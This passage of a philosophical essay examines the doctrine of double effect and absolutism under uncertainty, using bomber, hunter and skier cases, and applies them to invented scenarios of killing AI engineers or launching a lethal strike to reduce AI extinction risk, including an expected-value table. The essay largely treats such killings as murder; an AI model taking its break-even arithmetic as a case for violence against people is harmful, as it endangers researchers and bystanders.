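The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the conditions that the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* sets for applying the principle. In slightly simpler words:

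1. The act itself must be morally good or at least indifferent.
2. The agent may permit the bad effect but may not will it. If he could get the good effect without the bad one, he should.
3. The good effect must come from the act at least as immediately as the bad effect does, in the order of causes though not necessarily in time. It must not come by way of the bad effect.
4. The good effect must be desirable enough to make up for allowing the bad one.

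Philosophers usually test the doctrine of double effect with the example of two bomber pilots. The tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory and knows that the explosion will kill civilians who live nearby. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. Suppose both fight on the just side, and each raid kills ten thousand civilians and shortens the war by the same amount.

*The act itself.* Destroying a munitions factory in a just war is a permissible kind of act, so the tactical bomber meets this condition. Whether the terror bomber meets it depends on how his act is described. Dropping a bomb is neither good nor bad in itself, but the object of his act, what he chooses to do, is to kill civilians, so he fails it. Murphy (2013), in *The Principle of Double Effect*, recommends reading "the act itself" as the type of act, and he thinks examples of evil types are easy to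 find.

The tactical bomber and the terror bomber differ in what they will. The tactical bomber would be content if every civilian happened to be out of town that day, while the terror bomber needs them to be at home. If the tactical bomber could wait for a day when the civilians were away and still destroy the factory, he should.

In the tactical raid, the explosion destroys the factory and kills the neighbours, but only the loss of the factory weakens the enemy. Even if some people die seconds before the factory collapses, their deaths contribute nothing to that effect. In the terror raid, the explosion kills people, their deaths frighten the survivors, and the fear brings surrender, so the pilot gets the good effect by means of the bad one.

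The two pilots must pass or fail the condition of proportionate reason together, since the deaths and the military gain are equal. If the factory made only buttons, the tactical bomber would also be acting wrongly, although he intended none of the deaths. If the raid would end a war that was killing millions, both pilots would have a weighty enough reason, but the terror raid would still be wrong because it fails the other three conditions. In the traditional Catholic version, no number of lives saved can make the terror raid permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a secular version without absolutes, in which a justification that is good enough for the tactical raid may not be good enough for the terror raid.

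Other cases show that the three conditions the terror bomber fails are distinct, though his case makes them look like one. A witness who lies under oath to free an innocent man may harm nobody, but anyone who thinks perjury wrong in itself will say he fails the requirement that the act be good or indifferent. A man who uses exactly the force he needs against an attacker, but is delighted to have an excuse to kill him, breaks only the rule against willing the bad effect.

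### What a good goal does not excuse

Double effect does not permit every side effect of a good enough goal, though people often read it that way. The importance of the goal bears on only one of the four conditions, and it doesn't fully settle even that one. Suppose the tactical bomber could destroy his factory at midnight, when the streets around it are empty, but attacks at noon because he prefers to fly in daylight. However vital the factory is, its importance does not justify the deaths he causes, because he could have destroyed it without them. Likewise, preventing human extinction is as important as any goal, but its importance does not show that a particular harm is necessary to achieve it.

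Calling a death a side effect does not make it permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. He could truthfully say that he intended only to relieve the pain and merely foresaw the patient's death, but nobody would accept this as a justification. Catholic moralists also consider how bad the effect is, how certain it is, how closely it depends on the act, and how strong the agent's duty to prevent it is.

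The political philosopher Michael Walzer went further in 1977. He argued that an agent who foresees harming people must try to reduce the harm, even if he has to take more risk himself or give up some of the benefit. This demand is known as double intention, because the agent has to intend both the good result and the reduction of the harm. A pilot who takes it seriously might fly lower to aim better, although anti-aircraft guns would then be more likely to hit him. He might also give up surprise and warn the neighbourhood, an option that the philosophers' standard example leaves out. The customary law of war contains similar duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rules published by the International Committee of the Red Cross require attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and to give effective advance warning unless circumstances do not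 permit it.

Critics such as Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre conclude that only these further principles determine whether an act is permissible, and that "proportionate reason" is too vague to add anything. They have a point about the side effects that double effect allows, since knowing that the tactical bomber does not intend the deaths tells us little about whether he may go ahead. But their criticism does not apply to what double effect forbids. The terror bomber could give a warning, accept great personal danger and keep the number of victims as low as his plan permits, and he would still be killing people in order to frighten others.

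### Anscombe on "directing" one's intention

The last section left unanswered the objection that a person who refuses to kill one innocent man to save others has in effect killed the others. Elizabeth Anscombe (1961), in *War and Murder*, thought that double effect answered it and that no absolute prohibition could survive without the doctrine. She argues that if people are as answerable for everything they foresee as for what they do, then anyone who refuses to do a wicked thing murders whoever dies as a result, and can only weigh one evil against another. Under double effect, his refusal is not murder, because he neither aimed at the death nor chose it as a means, and his only alternative was absolutely forbidden.

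Anscombe, an English Catholic philosopher, was writing for a book on nuclear weapons, and she was angrier with her fellow Catholics than with unbelievers. She thought they had abused the principle of double effect since the seventeenth century, when philosophers began to treat an intention as an inner act that a person can produce at will. On that view, a person can make any deed innocent by telling himself what he means to be doing. Seventeenth-century casuists had taught that a servant may hold the ladder for his criminal master if he only means to keep his job, and that a man may offer money for a spiritual benefit if he thinks of it as an inducement and not a price. The Vatican condemned such doctrines. Anscombe saw the same abuse in the devout bomber who obliterates a city and tells himself that the deaths are accidental, and in a schoolmaster who told a Catholic boy that the people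 of Hiroshima were there by accident.

Her remedy is to look at what the agent does to reach his end, because people intend the means they take, whatever they tell themselves. A private man who says he killed in self-defence must be able to say that the death was a side effect of warding off the attack. He can't say this if he laid poison for his enemy, because poison wards off an attack only by killing the attacker. She admits that some cases are borderline but says that obliterating a city is not one of them, and she quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that people can tell day from night even though twilight exists.

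Anscombe also sets out who counts as innocent. She holds that an attacker may target only people who are engaged in an objectively unjust proceeding that he has the right to make his concern or, more commonly, who are unjustly attacking him. He may then also attack their supply lines and arms factories. People who grow crops or make clothes are innocent even if their work helps the enemy to survive, and targeting them is murderous. Dumitrescu (2019), in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, doubts that she can maintain this position and challenges her assumption that someone who bombs a munitions factory merely foresees the civilian deaths.

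She does allow rulers and their soldiers to choose the deaths of enemy fighters, and she warns that anyone who can persuade himself that soldiers don't intend such deaths will be able to justify anything. Finnis, Grisez and their colleague Joseph Boyle disagree with her, holding that even soldiers should intend only to stop the enemy.

People can also deceive themselves into thinking that a harm was intended. In experiments by Joshua Knobe, people were more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapproved of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a man who steers a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and into a track worker. Many people will say that he meant to kill the worker, but they call the death a side effect if he was saving five people. An opponent of a bombing raid may likewise call the deaths intended because he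 already thinks the raid is wrong.

### Could the terror bomber need them only to seem dead?

Anscombe's remedy works if there is a fact about what an agent's means include. Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher hostile to double effect, argued in a Tanner Lecture that an agent's means include much less than people suppose. He took his theory of intention from Anscombe's own book on the subject, which holds that a person's intentions depend on which of his beliefs explain his conduct.

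Bennett tests this by asking whether each pilot would have been less likely to fly if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on which of his other beliefs we also allow to change.

- If nothing else changes, both fly. The terror bomber still believes that morale will fall, and the tactical bomber still believes that the factory will blow up.
- If everything changes that his beliefs about cause and effect imply, both stay at home. The terror bomber concludes that morale will hold. The tactical bomber, who thinks he can't hit the factory without killing its neighbours, concludes that it must have survived.
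- If only the *results* of the deaths change, the pilots differ. The terror bomber cancels, because without deaths there is no fear. The tactical bomber flies, because the factory's destruction isn't a result of the deaths.

The third version gives the expected verdict that only the terror bomber intends to kill. Bennett then asks, in effect, whether the terror bomber would have cancelled the raid if he had believed that his victims would come back to life after the surrender. He would not have, because he needs their bodies to be lifeless only long enough to convince the enemy that they are dead. He knows the condition will be permanent, but its permanence does nothing for his plan. So by the same test that separated him from the tactical bomber, he does not intend their deaths. Similarly, an arsonist doesn't intend to destroy a building permanently, since he needs it to be in ashes only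 until the insurance company pays. Bennett thinks these results are absurd and blames the idea of "intended as a means" for them.

This is the problem of closeness. If agents intend only the bare minimum that their plans require, almost nobody intends to kill, and the principle hardly forbids anything. The problem would matter for AI too, although none of these philosophers discusses AI. The man with the list of six engineers in the last section could say that he only needs them to be unable to work until the danger has passed.

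The quick repairs do not work well. Philippa Foot suggested that a defender of the principle might deny that a harm is a side effect when it is "too close" to what the agent intends, but Bennett objects that nobody has explained what closeness is or why it should matter. Charles Fried said that blowing a man to pieces *is* harming him. Bennett answers that a man's pulling a trigger may be the same act as his killing his wife, yet he may have intended to pull the trigger without intending to kill her. Gilbert Harman pointed out that someone who has never distinguished "dead for now" from "dead for good" can't intend one without the other. That covers most real bombers, but not one who has given the difference even a moment's idle thought. McMahan adds that such repairs can prove too much. Suppose someone can stop a murderous attacker only with a flame-thrower. If killing is so close to disabling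 that she must intend both, Aquinas's defence of self-defence fails.

Finnis, Grisez and Boyle accept much of the narrow view. On their strict account, a person intends only what belongs to the plan he adopts, seen from his own point of view. Their test case is an operation once performed in obstructed labour, in which a surgeon crushed the baby's skull to save the mother. They hold that the surgeon plans to make the head smaller, and that the death, though certain, is a side effect. Many Catholic moralists condemn this operation as direct killing but allow a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb. Bennett could find no unconfused way to separate the two operations, and to that extent he agrees with the strict account.

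On the strict account, we can still say that the terror bomber intends to kill. A plan contains what the planner has settled on, and an ordinary terror bomber has settled on killing people until the enemy gives in. The man with six names has to make sure that each engineer is dead, so he has settled on their deaths. This seems a good answer for killers as they usually are, but it is much weaker against one who knows Bennett's argument and words his plan to exclude the deaths. Anscombe would say that this killer is again making speeches to himself about what he intends.

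Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, revised the principle so that it depends less on how the agent's plan is worded. He distinguishes direct from indirect agency. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they are harmed through it. In indirect agency, he has no such use for them. The terror bomber may not need his victims dead, but he does need the explosion to hit them. The man with the list needs his bullets to hit the engineers. Quinn's roughly Kantian reason for thinking direct agency worse is that the agent presumes his victims are available for his purposes.

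Quinn's version has drawbacks. It is not absolute, because he holds only that harmful direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency. It may also condemn too much. McMahan points out that a court that summons a juror deliberately involves her in its business and restricts her liberty, yet nobody thinks double effect should condemn jury duty. Quinn anticipated this difficulty and proposed that intention only aggravates acts that would infringe a right anyway. McMahan replies with the example of a nephew who sends his rich uncle out into a storm to roll up the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him. The request would violate no right if the nephew merely wanted dry seats, so on Quinn's theory the murderous hope makes no difference, which seems wrong. Self-defence is also a problem, since a person who turns a flame-thrower on an attacker is certainly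 involving him in her plans.

An absolutist could combine Quinn's description of the wrong with Anscombe's restriction to the innocent. The rule would then forbid lethal attacks that target innocent people because hitting them serves the attacker's purpose, whether or not he needs them dead. Anscombe comes close to this when she calls it murderous to make such people a target. The combined rule condemns the terror bomber and the man with the list, but not self-defence. It also condemns the skull-crushing operation, a result many Catholics would welcome and Finnis would not.

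Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the closeness problem. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, defends the principle but says a criterion of closeness is extremely difficult to specify. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up* surveys the versions of the objection and concludes that the best of them, a dilemma, remains unsolved. Ordinary people are less troubled by the problem. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp open *Quinn on Double Effect* with a Talmudic saying that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death.

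### Does the intention make the act wrong, or only the agent?

Some critics accept that the two pilots have different intentions but deny that this affects what they may do. McMahan, who defends double effect, writes in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009) that these critics had probably reduced it to a minority position among moral philosophers over the previous four decades. In his version of the bomber case, the outward acts are identical. A children's hospital stands beside a military facility, and one bombing run will destroy both. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility, while the terror bomber wants to destroy the hospital and hits the facility because that makes the biggest explosion.

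Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined one of the pilots asking beforehand whether he may drop his bombs. She thought it would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on what he finds when he examines his own intentions, because the reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world, such as how many children will die and how much the facility matters. T. M. Scanlon agrees that a bad intention doesn't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. He thinks it shows what is faulty in the agent's reasoning, and so bears on our judgment of the agent. Frances Kamm adds that the victims have no right that the pilot act only for good reasons.

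McMahan replies that people don't have to inspect their own minds to find out what they may do, since they usually form their intentions after answering that question. A terror bomber who asks already has a reason for the raid and wants to know whether he may act on it. Both sides agree that terrorising a population can't justify killing children, so the answer is that he may not drop the bombs *for that reason*, though he could drop them to destroy the facility.

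Thomson's other well-known case is Alfred, who wants his dying wife dead and buys what he takes to be poison. It is in fact the only cure for her illness, and Thomson says that surely he may give it to her. McMahan answers that he may give it to her, but not in order to kill her. Some of the case's force also comes from Alfred's mistake. A loving husband who reasonably believed it was poison would also save his wife by giving it to her, but in one sense of "may" he may not give it to her.

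Scanlon replies that people can't choose what to see as a reason. If Alfred can't choose to act from a good motive, a rule that permits the act only with a good motive gives him no guidance. McMahan thinks this argument proves too much. If a man could easily save a stranger but has nothing to gain from it and is unmoved by her need, Scanlon's reasoning implies that he does nothing wrong by letting her die, because he can't choose to act on her need, which is the only reason to save her.

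McMahan argues that Kamm's objection also threatens the distinction between killing and letting die, which she and Thomson want to keep. In his example, a man is about to be murdered, and a bystander could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of the bystander's own bones. The bystander is therefore permitted to decline. But he notices that the man's organs could save several patients and that the murderer might damage them, so he shoots the man himself. The victim loses nothing by this, since he would have died at the same time anyway, but nearly everyone still thinks he has a right not to be killed by the bystander. If a right can depend on whether an agent kills or lets die, it is hard to see why a right could not also depend on whether he kills as a means or as a side effect.

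Bennett's doubt is more basic, and McMahan's arguments do not remove it. Bennett points out that the tactical bomber will also be glad to hear that many civilians have died, because it shows that his bombs hit the right place. Both bombers skilfully follow a course that they know leads to the civilians' deaths. In a later book, quoted in E-International Relations, Bennett suggested that the tactical bomber's attitude is in a way worse, since he is treating his victims "as nothing". A pilot who meets Walzer's demand, by giving up surprise or risking his own life to spare the neighbours, is not treating them as nothing, but one who makes no such effort may deserve Bennett's description.

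The critics are most persuasive when the two raids are outwardly identical, as in McMahan's example, but real plans seldom match so closely. A pilot who wants frightened survivors will choose a crowded hour, give no warning and come back if too few people died. A pilot who wants the factory destroyed has no reason to do any of this. Thomson could still say that these are differences in expected harm and that the intention only helps to predict them. But if she is right, non-pacifists need another explanation of why the side that may bomb factories may not bomb nurseries for the same military gain. McMahan doubts that the critics have an explanation as good as the one they reject.

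Even if a bad intention can make an act wrong, it doesn't follow that other people must prevent the act. McMahan imagines a commander whose raid on a military facility is justified despite the deaths it will cause in the hospital next door. One of his two pilots has the right motive but will probably be shot down or miss. The other is an excellent pilot but wants only to destroy the hospital. McMahan thinks the commander may send the second pilot, even though that pilot will act wrongly in dropping the bombs, because each man is responsible for his own intentions.

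## Absolute rules when outcomes are uncertain

Suppose a commander accepts double effect, and AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at 10%. That forecast affects whether a strike meets the fourth condition, proportionate reason, because a 10% risk is a stronger reason to strike than a one-in-a-million risk. It also affects whether he has time to try something less harmful first, and how much money, effort and personal danger his duty to protect people requires.

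A man who plans to kill the six engineers able to finish a dangerous system chooses the same act for the same purpose whether he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 90%. In both cases, the killing is his means of preventing it. John Paul II argues in paragraph 77 of *Veritatis Splendor* that foreseeable consequences belong to the circumstances of an act, so they can make an evil act less grave but can't change what kind of act it is. On this view, someone who killed the engineers out of sincere fear of extinction would be less guilty than someone who killed them for a rival company's money, but both would be murderers.

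Some probabilities matter to what kind of act a killing is. Shooting a man who is attacking other people may be defence rather than murder, and an onlooker may be unsure whether he is attacking. But a survey about the future of AI gives almost no evidence of what a particular engineer is doing today.

### How small a benefit would reverse the verdict

The strike in the invented example was expected to kill 500,050 people and save 82 million, assuming it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Nobody has measured any such effect, so it matters how small the cut could be before the strike would be expected to kill more people than it saved.

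The strike breaks even when the cut in risk, multiplied by 8.2 billion people, equals 500,050 deaths. That requires a cut of about 0.006 percentage points, or one chance in 16,400.

| Assumed cut in extinction risk (percentage points) | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths from the strike | The sum favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82,000,000 | 500,050 | striking |
| 0.1 | 8,200,000 | 500,050 | striking |
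| 0.01 | 820,000 | 500,050 | striking |
| 0.006 | 492,000 | 500,050 | not striking |
| 0.001 | 82,000 | 500,050 | not striking |

The break-even point depends on the other guesses. If the war the strike might start would kill a billion people instead of 10 million, the cut would have to be about 0.6 points.

No existing estimate is precise enough to show a difference of 0.006 percentage points, the break-even cut. The AI Impacts surveys have produced medians of both 5% and 10%, a gap about 800 times as large. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's smallest figure, 0.08%, is 13 times the break-even cut, and it is for a lesser catastrophe.

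Such a low break-even point helps an advocate of the strike if only the size of the cut in risk is in doubt, because he then needs to know only that it is bigger than 0.006 points. But a strike might also raise the risk, for instance by persuading a rival government to race. Suppose it will either lower the risk by one point or raise it by one point. The expected number of lives saved then exceeds the expected toll only if the chance that the strike lowers the risk is above about 50.3%. At 60% the expected saving is 16.4 million lives, 33 times the expected toll, but at 50% it is zero.

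The expected-value case for a strike therefore depends almost entirely on whether it would help on balance. A person with good grounds for 60% confidence that it would help could make a strong case. But uncertainty about the outcome makes proportionate reason hard to establish under double effect, because the 50 workers will certainly die and the intended benefit may turn out to be a harm.

### Does *Veritatis Splendor* rule out all weighing?

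John Paul II seems to go further. In the same paragraph 77 he writes that "an exhaustive rational calculation" of the good and evil effects of an act "is not possible." He asks how anyone can establish proportions when the criteria for measuring them remain obscure.

The objection that proportionalists rely on obscure criteria also seems to count against double effect. The tactical bomber must judge whether destroying the factory is important enough to justify the deaths of people living nearby. He can't list every consequence of the raid any more than a proportionalist can, and he has no agreed unit for weighing the factory's destruction against those deaths. If obscure criteria make every such judgement worthless, nobody could show that he had a proportionate reason, and double effect would not permit any serious harm.

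The paragraph as a whole supports a narrower reading. John Paul II begins by granting that responsibility requires people to consider the goods they will obtain and the evils they will avoid. He denies that weighing these can determine whether a kind of act is good or bad in itself. Under double effect, the agent weighs an act's effects only after the act has met the other three conditions, to decide whether to go ahead in this case.

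He also asks how an "absolute obligation" could rest on such debatable calculations. Double effect normally permits an act rather than requiring it, so a person who can't tell whether his reason is proportionate can usually hold back without doing wrong. A consequentialist must justify holding back by its expected outcome, as he would any other act. The difference is smaller for a head of government, who may have a grave duty to defend people and so can't assume that inaction is permissible.

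John Paul II's stress on the impossibility of "exhaustive" calculation helps his case less. An expected-value reasoner doesn't claim to know every consequence either, and weighs the foreseeable ones by their probability. And if the impossibility of calculation were the main reason for absolute prohibitions, a sufficiently reliable forecaster would remove that reason. But John Paul II makes it only a supplementary point, after arguing that consequences can't change what kind of act someone performs.

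Double effect therefore relies on rough judgements, which work well enough at the extremes. Nobody needs a common unit to see that a button factory isn't worth ten thousand lives. The strike falls between the extremes, so two conscientious people could apply the same four conditions to it and disagree.

### A small chance of killing an innocent person

Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Absolutists are the strictest deontologists, and they think that certain acts are always wrong. Uncertainty gives them a harder problem than how to measure proportion, because people often don't know whether the act they are considering is one of those acts. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, pressed this objection with a case about two skiers, which Tarsney (2018) retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*.

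Skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots that skier. The marksman believes he ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save innocent lives, but must never kill an innocent person who endangers others by accident. He can't tell whether the skiers know they are endangering anyone.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) identifies three positions an absolutist could take on an act that might be of the forbidden kind.

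- It is wrong if there is any chance at all. Almost every act has some tiny chance of killing an innocent person, so this would forbid ordinary life. In a popular restatement, *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, the example is a person who might be carrying a deadly disease without knowing it. Since that is always possible, no one could go near anyone.
- It is wrong only if the agent is certain. Then the prohibition almost never applies, because people are almost never completely certain of anything.
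- It is wrong if the probability is above some limit. This sounds sensible, but it gives inconsistent verdicts when someone combines two acts.

The inconsistency arises in the skier case if the limit is 10% and the marksman thinks each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The rule permits him to shoot either skier, whatever he does about the other. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.92 × 0.92, or 84.64%, so if he shoots both there is a 15.36% chance that he kills at least one innocent person. That is over the limit, so the rule forbids shooting both although it permits each shot. If he obeys by shooting only one, he lets ten people die whom he could have saved with a second shot as well justified as the first.

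One way out is to apply the limit to the whole series, so that shooting the first skier uses up most of the permitted risk. Huemer thinks this is tolerable for two acts but hopeless for a large number. Suppose courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was one in ten thousand, a thousandth of the limit and a far stricter standard than real courts apply. If every defendant stood right at that standard, the combined risk of punishing an innocent person would still pass 10% after 1,054 convictions, and the courts would then have to stop convicting. If each juror instead had to count only her own past verdicts, one defendant might need to be 95% likely to be guilty and another 99%, depending on who was on the jury.

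Huemer prefers the trial example to the skier example because, as he notes, many absolutists, including Anscombe, would not accept that it is wrong to shoot someone who threatens others by accident. The skier example may therefore pose no problem for them. The prohibition on punishing the innocent is much less controversial.

### Choosing to kill and taking a risk

A defender of double effect can reply that Huemer's choice between three answers depends on a mistake about what the prohibition covers. It forbids intending to kill an innocent person, but not every act that might result in such a death. A motorist knows that she might hit a pedestrian, but she doesn't intend to, so the absolute rule does not apply to her drive. She must instead meet the ordinary duties of care and weigh how much the journey matters. People can then observe a zero limit for intentional killing and still take everyday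 risks.

Huemer raises two difficulties for this reply. One, which Jackson and Smith had already pointed out, is that people can't be absolutely certain of their own intentions, so there might be a tiny chance that even the careful motorist has a murderous one. Huemer concedes that the absolutist could deal with this by counting only conscious intentions. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) gives the better answer that the rule concerns what a person does intentionally, not what she believes about her intentions. She can therefore be wrong about her intentions without having broken the rule.

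The other difficulty is more serious because the agent is sometimes unsure whether the person they intend to harm is guilty. Defenders of double effect think it can be right to use force deliberately on the guilty, so they must say how likely someone's guilt has to be before force is permissible. It won't help to say that the rule forbids only acts whose aim is to harm *someone innocent*. Huemer imagines a terror bomber who uses this defence. The bomber says he didn't care whether the people in the city were innocent, and that his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been enemy soldiers. Defenders of double effect will reject this excuse because he had good reason to believe the people were innocent, but they then have to say how much evidence is enough.

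The older Catholic casuists, who wrote handbooks on difficult cases of conscience, had a stock example of this kind of doubt. A hunter hears a rustle in the undergrowth and can't see whether it is a deer or a man. They held that he may not shoot. Even if he intends only to kill a deer, he would be choosing to shoot whatever was there, knowing that it might be a man.

John Paul II writes that the Church's casuistry concerned only cases where the law was uncertain, and never questioned the absolute prohibitions. The hunter's case is slightly different, because the law against killing the innocent is clear and he is unsure what is behind the bush. Many casuists let a person who doubted whether a law bound him follow a reasonable opinion that it didn't. They did not extend this to the hunter, because an opinion about the law cannot settle a doubt about a fact.

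The motorist endangers people who happen to be near something else she is doing, whereas the hunter aims at the very thing that may be a man. This suggests that an agent unsure whether bystanders will be hurt should weigh the risk against his reasons, while an agent unsure whether his target is someone he may not target must settle that question before he acts. The distinction fits double effect, though it is worked out here from the rules and does not come from Huemer or the casuists.

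This division removes much of the objection, since most of ordinary life involves no target. The objection remains for soldiers, police officers, judges and anyone else who uses force on people believed to be guilty. They can't wait for absolute certainty. Even church courts require only "moral certainty", which excludes reasonable doubt but not every conceivable error.

### Must the hunter check, or calculate?

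Tenenbaum, a defender of deontology, thinks the search for a correct probability starts from the wrong model. He calls it the multiplicative model, which multiplies the value or seriousness of an act by the probability that the act will occur. That makes sense for someone trying to maximise something, as an investor does. But a person who refuses to lie isn't trying to minimise the amount of lying, so it's unclear what the product of "wrongness" and "probability" would measure.

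In his view, moral rules apply to intentional acts, and what a person knows helps determine which acts are open to her. He gives the example of a man who has promised to do something for his wife but can't remember what. Buying yogurt is the most likely candidate, though still not very likely. The man can buy yogurt in the hope that it was what he promised, but he can't intentionally keep his promise, because he doesn't know what it was. His ignorance changes which act he can perform, not the probability of the same act.

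The rule against killing bystanders therefore requires an agent to find out whether someone is a bystander rather than calculate. If the person standing next to a terrorist may be either a bodyguard or a passer-by, Tenenbaum says, one must make sure it is the bodyguard before shooting. This is like the hunter's case, except that there is certainly a person in the bushes. The natural point to stop investigating is when one knows.

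Risk still matters, because separate rules cover risky acts. Tenenbaum imagines driving a truck across fields where children too short for the driver to see are playing. Driving there would be wrong in July, when the children are on holiday, even to deliver food for a famine. In September, when farmers keep the children away for the harvest, a driver with the same load ought to cross. Tenenbaum illustrates such rules with a theory that forbids killing, forbids endangering a life except to secure a very significant good, and permits trivial risks. The boundaries between these acts are vague, but he thinks the acts differ in kind, not just in degree.

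His account handles the hunter well as long as the hunter can look. It is less clear what it implies if he can't. Tenenbaum thinks that if you can't find out whether a dinner guest is vegetarian, through no fault of your own, the duty to serve her a vegetarian meal no longer applies in its original form. It would be alarming if the duty not to kill a man in the bushes lapsed in the same way. Presumably the rule against endangering lives would then forbid the shot, since getting venison isn't important enough to justify the risk. But this rule has an exception for very significant goods, and preventing human extinction is surely one. So a person who thought that an engineer *might* be knowingly releasing a lethal system, and couldn't find out, could appeal to the exception, and the catastrophe estimate would then count in favour of attacking him. The casuists' rule, read strictly, would exclude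 it. Tenenbaum doesn't discuss such a case.

His reading of the basic rule is stricter than double effect in another respect. He notes that someone who knowingly kills can break a command not to kill, even if he foresees the death without intending it. On that reading, the attacker in the invented strike example can't plead that he is only risking the lives of the 50 workers, because he knows that they will die.

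### Limits that rest on each person's complaint

Other philosophers have kept the limit and tried to remove the inconsistency. *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty: A Reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch 2008) argues that the limit survives if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. In the numbers above, each skier faces an 8% chance of dying while innocent. Shooting the second skier doesn't add to the first one's risk, so neither has a stronger complaint if the marksman shoots both. On this view, he may shoot either skier or both.

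Huemer finds a similar rule absurd in other cases. He sets the limit at 10% and imagines a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it, each of which would save many more lives than it took. The soldier could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He could bomb a building containing 500 people, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent. Or he could have a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each inhabitant of the ten cities would have only a 10% chance of dying, so none of them would face a risk above the limit, but the brother would. If the soldier could only choose between shooting the brother and destroying a city, the rule would require him to destroy a city.

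This objection is decisive against a rule about individual risk that stands alone. It is less damaging to someone who also accepts the prohibition on direct killing. He would reject the missile before considering limits, because destroying a city to frighten its government is terror bombing whichever city the computer picks. But he would still have to prefer bombing the building to shooting the brother, even though the expected number of innocent deaths is 50 for the bombing and about 0.1 for the shooting. A more plausible version would compare the number of people at risk as well as the risk to each, but that is a step back toward adding up harms.

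### Tarsney's limit of one half

Tarsney uses a principle called stochastic dominance to try to explain why there should be a limit at all, and why it should be in one place rather than another. Suppose one lottery ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning at least $2. For any prize amount, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more, so there is no reason to choose the first ticket.

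He applies this to someone who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. An absolutist about promises ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as keeping a promise, enjoying the game when there was no promise, painting when there was no promise, and breaking a promise. If the chance of a promise is 50%, painting has a 50% chance of the best outcome, and the game has none. Both have a 50% chance of an outcome at least as good as enjoying the game when there was no promise. Painting is certain to be at least as good as painting when there was no promise, while the game has only a 50% chance of that. Painting therefore dominates the game. If the chance of a promise drops to 49%, the game has a 51% chance of an outcome at least as good as enjoying the game when there was no promise, and painting no longer dominates. The threshold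 of one half follows from the ranking, so no one has to choose it.

Tarsney notes that a similar limit, called probabiliorism, has a history in Catholic moral theology. A limit of one half would let the hunter fire when there was a 49% chance of hitting a man. Tarsney admits that this limit looks much too lax for grave matters, such as a judge deciding whether to punish someone who may be innocent. He presents it as a minimum to which deontologists may add stricter principles, and he concedes that it will be hard to make the limit depend on the gravity of the wrong without resorting to expected-value reasoning.

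He answers the combination problem by judging each choice separately and denying that a pair of choices has a risk of its own. If shooting each skier is permissible, so is shooting both, even with a single bullet. He accepts the odd consequence that the marksman may use the single bullet only if he could also have shot the skiers one at a time. If the marksman could only shoot both or neither, he would face one choice, and the combined risk would count against him.

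Tarsney closes with a step-by-step argument against absolutism. Suppose a person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do the same, and so one person may do it a thousand times, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or with one master button. The chance that at least one innocent person dies is now about 99.996%, and the expected number of deaths is ten. It seems strange to forbid the same act if she knows that exactly ten will die, and stranger to forbid it because she knows their names. The conclusion is that she may kill ten named innocent people to save ten thousand, so absolutism is false. Tarsney thinks an absolutist should reject the step to the master button, because pressing it is one choice rather than a thousand.

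Double effect offers another answer, which Tarsney doesn't consider. If the thousand risks are risks to bystanders, the conclusion is only that a person may cause ten foreseen deaths to save ten thousand, which defenders of double effect already accept in some cases. Knowing the victims' names makes no difference. If instead each button fires at a person who may be innocent, as in Tarsney's illustration, anyone who agrees with the casuists about the hunter will object to the first step. Their rule would be to remove even a 1% doubt about a target or hold fire. Tarsney says that denying the first step paralyses people, which is true of a ban on all risks but much less true of a ban on shooting at people whose guilt is in reasonable doubt.

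An absolute rule against punishing the innocent is hard to apply to institutions. A court that convicts only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt will still convict some innocent people, and its judges know this. The absolutist can reply that no judge ever chooses to punish someone she believes innocent, and that the errors are foreseen side effects of having courts. Huemer thinks setting up such a system is wrong on the absolutist's own terms, since someone knows that it will punish the innocent. The absolutist's reply is reasonable, but how many wrongful convictions are acceptable then depends on a judgement of proportion, which is the kind of weighing that absolutists distrust.

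### Ignoring very small chances

A simpler idea is to ignore very small probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that this seriously damages rational decision-making, however remote the possibilities. One problem may be that what someone can ignore depends on whether he thinks in days or years. A daily risk of one in ten thousand looks negligible, but running it every day for a year gives about a 3.6% chance of disaster. In the case of the strike, anyone who ignored chances below one in ten thousand would have to treat a cut of 0.006 percentage points in extinction risk as nothing, although on the invented figures it would save half a million lives in expectation.

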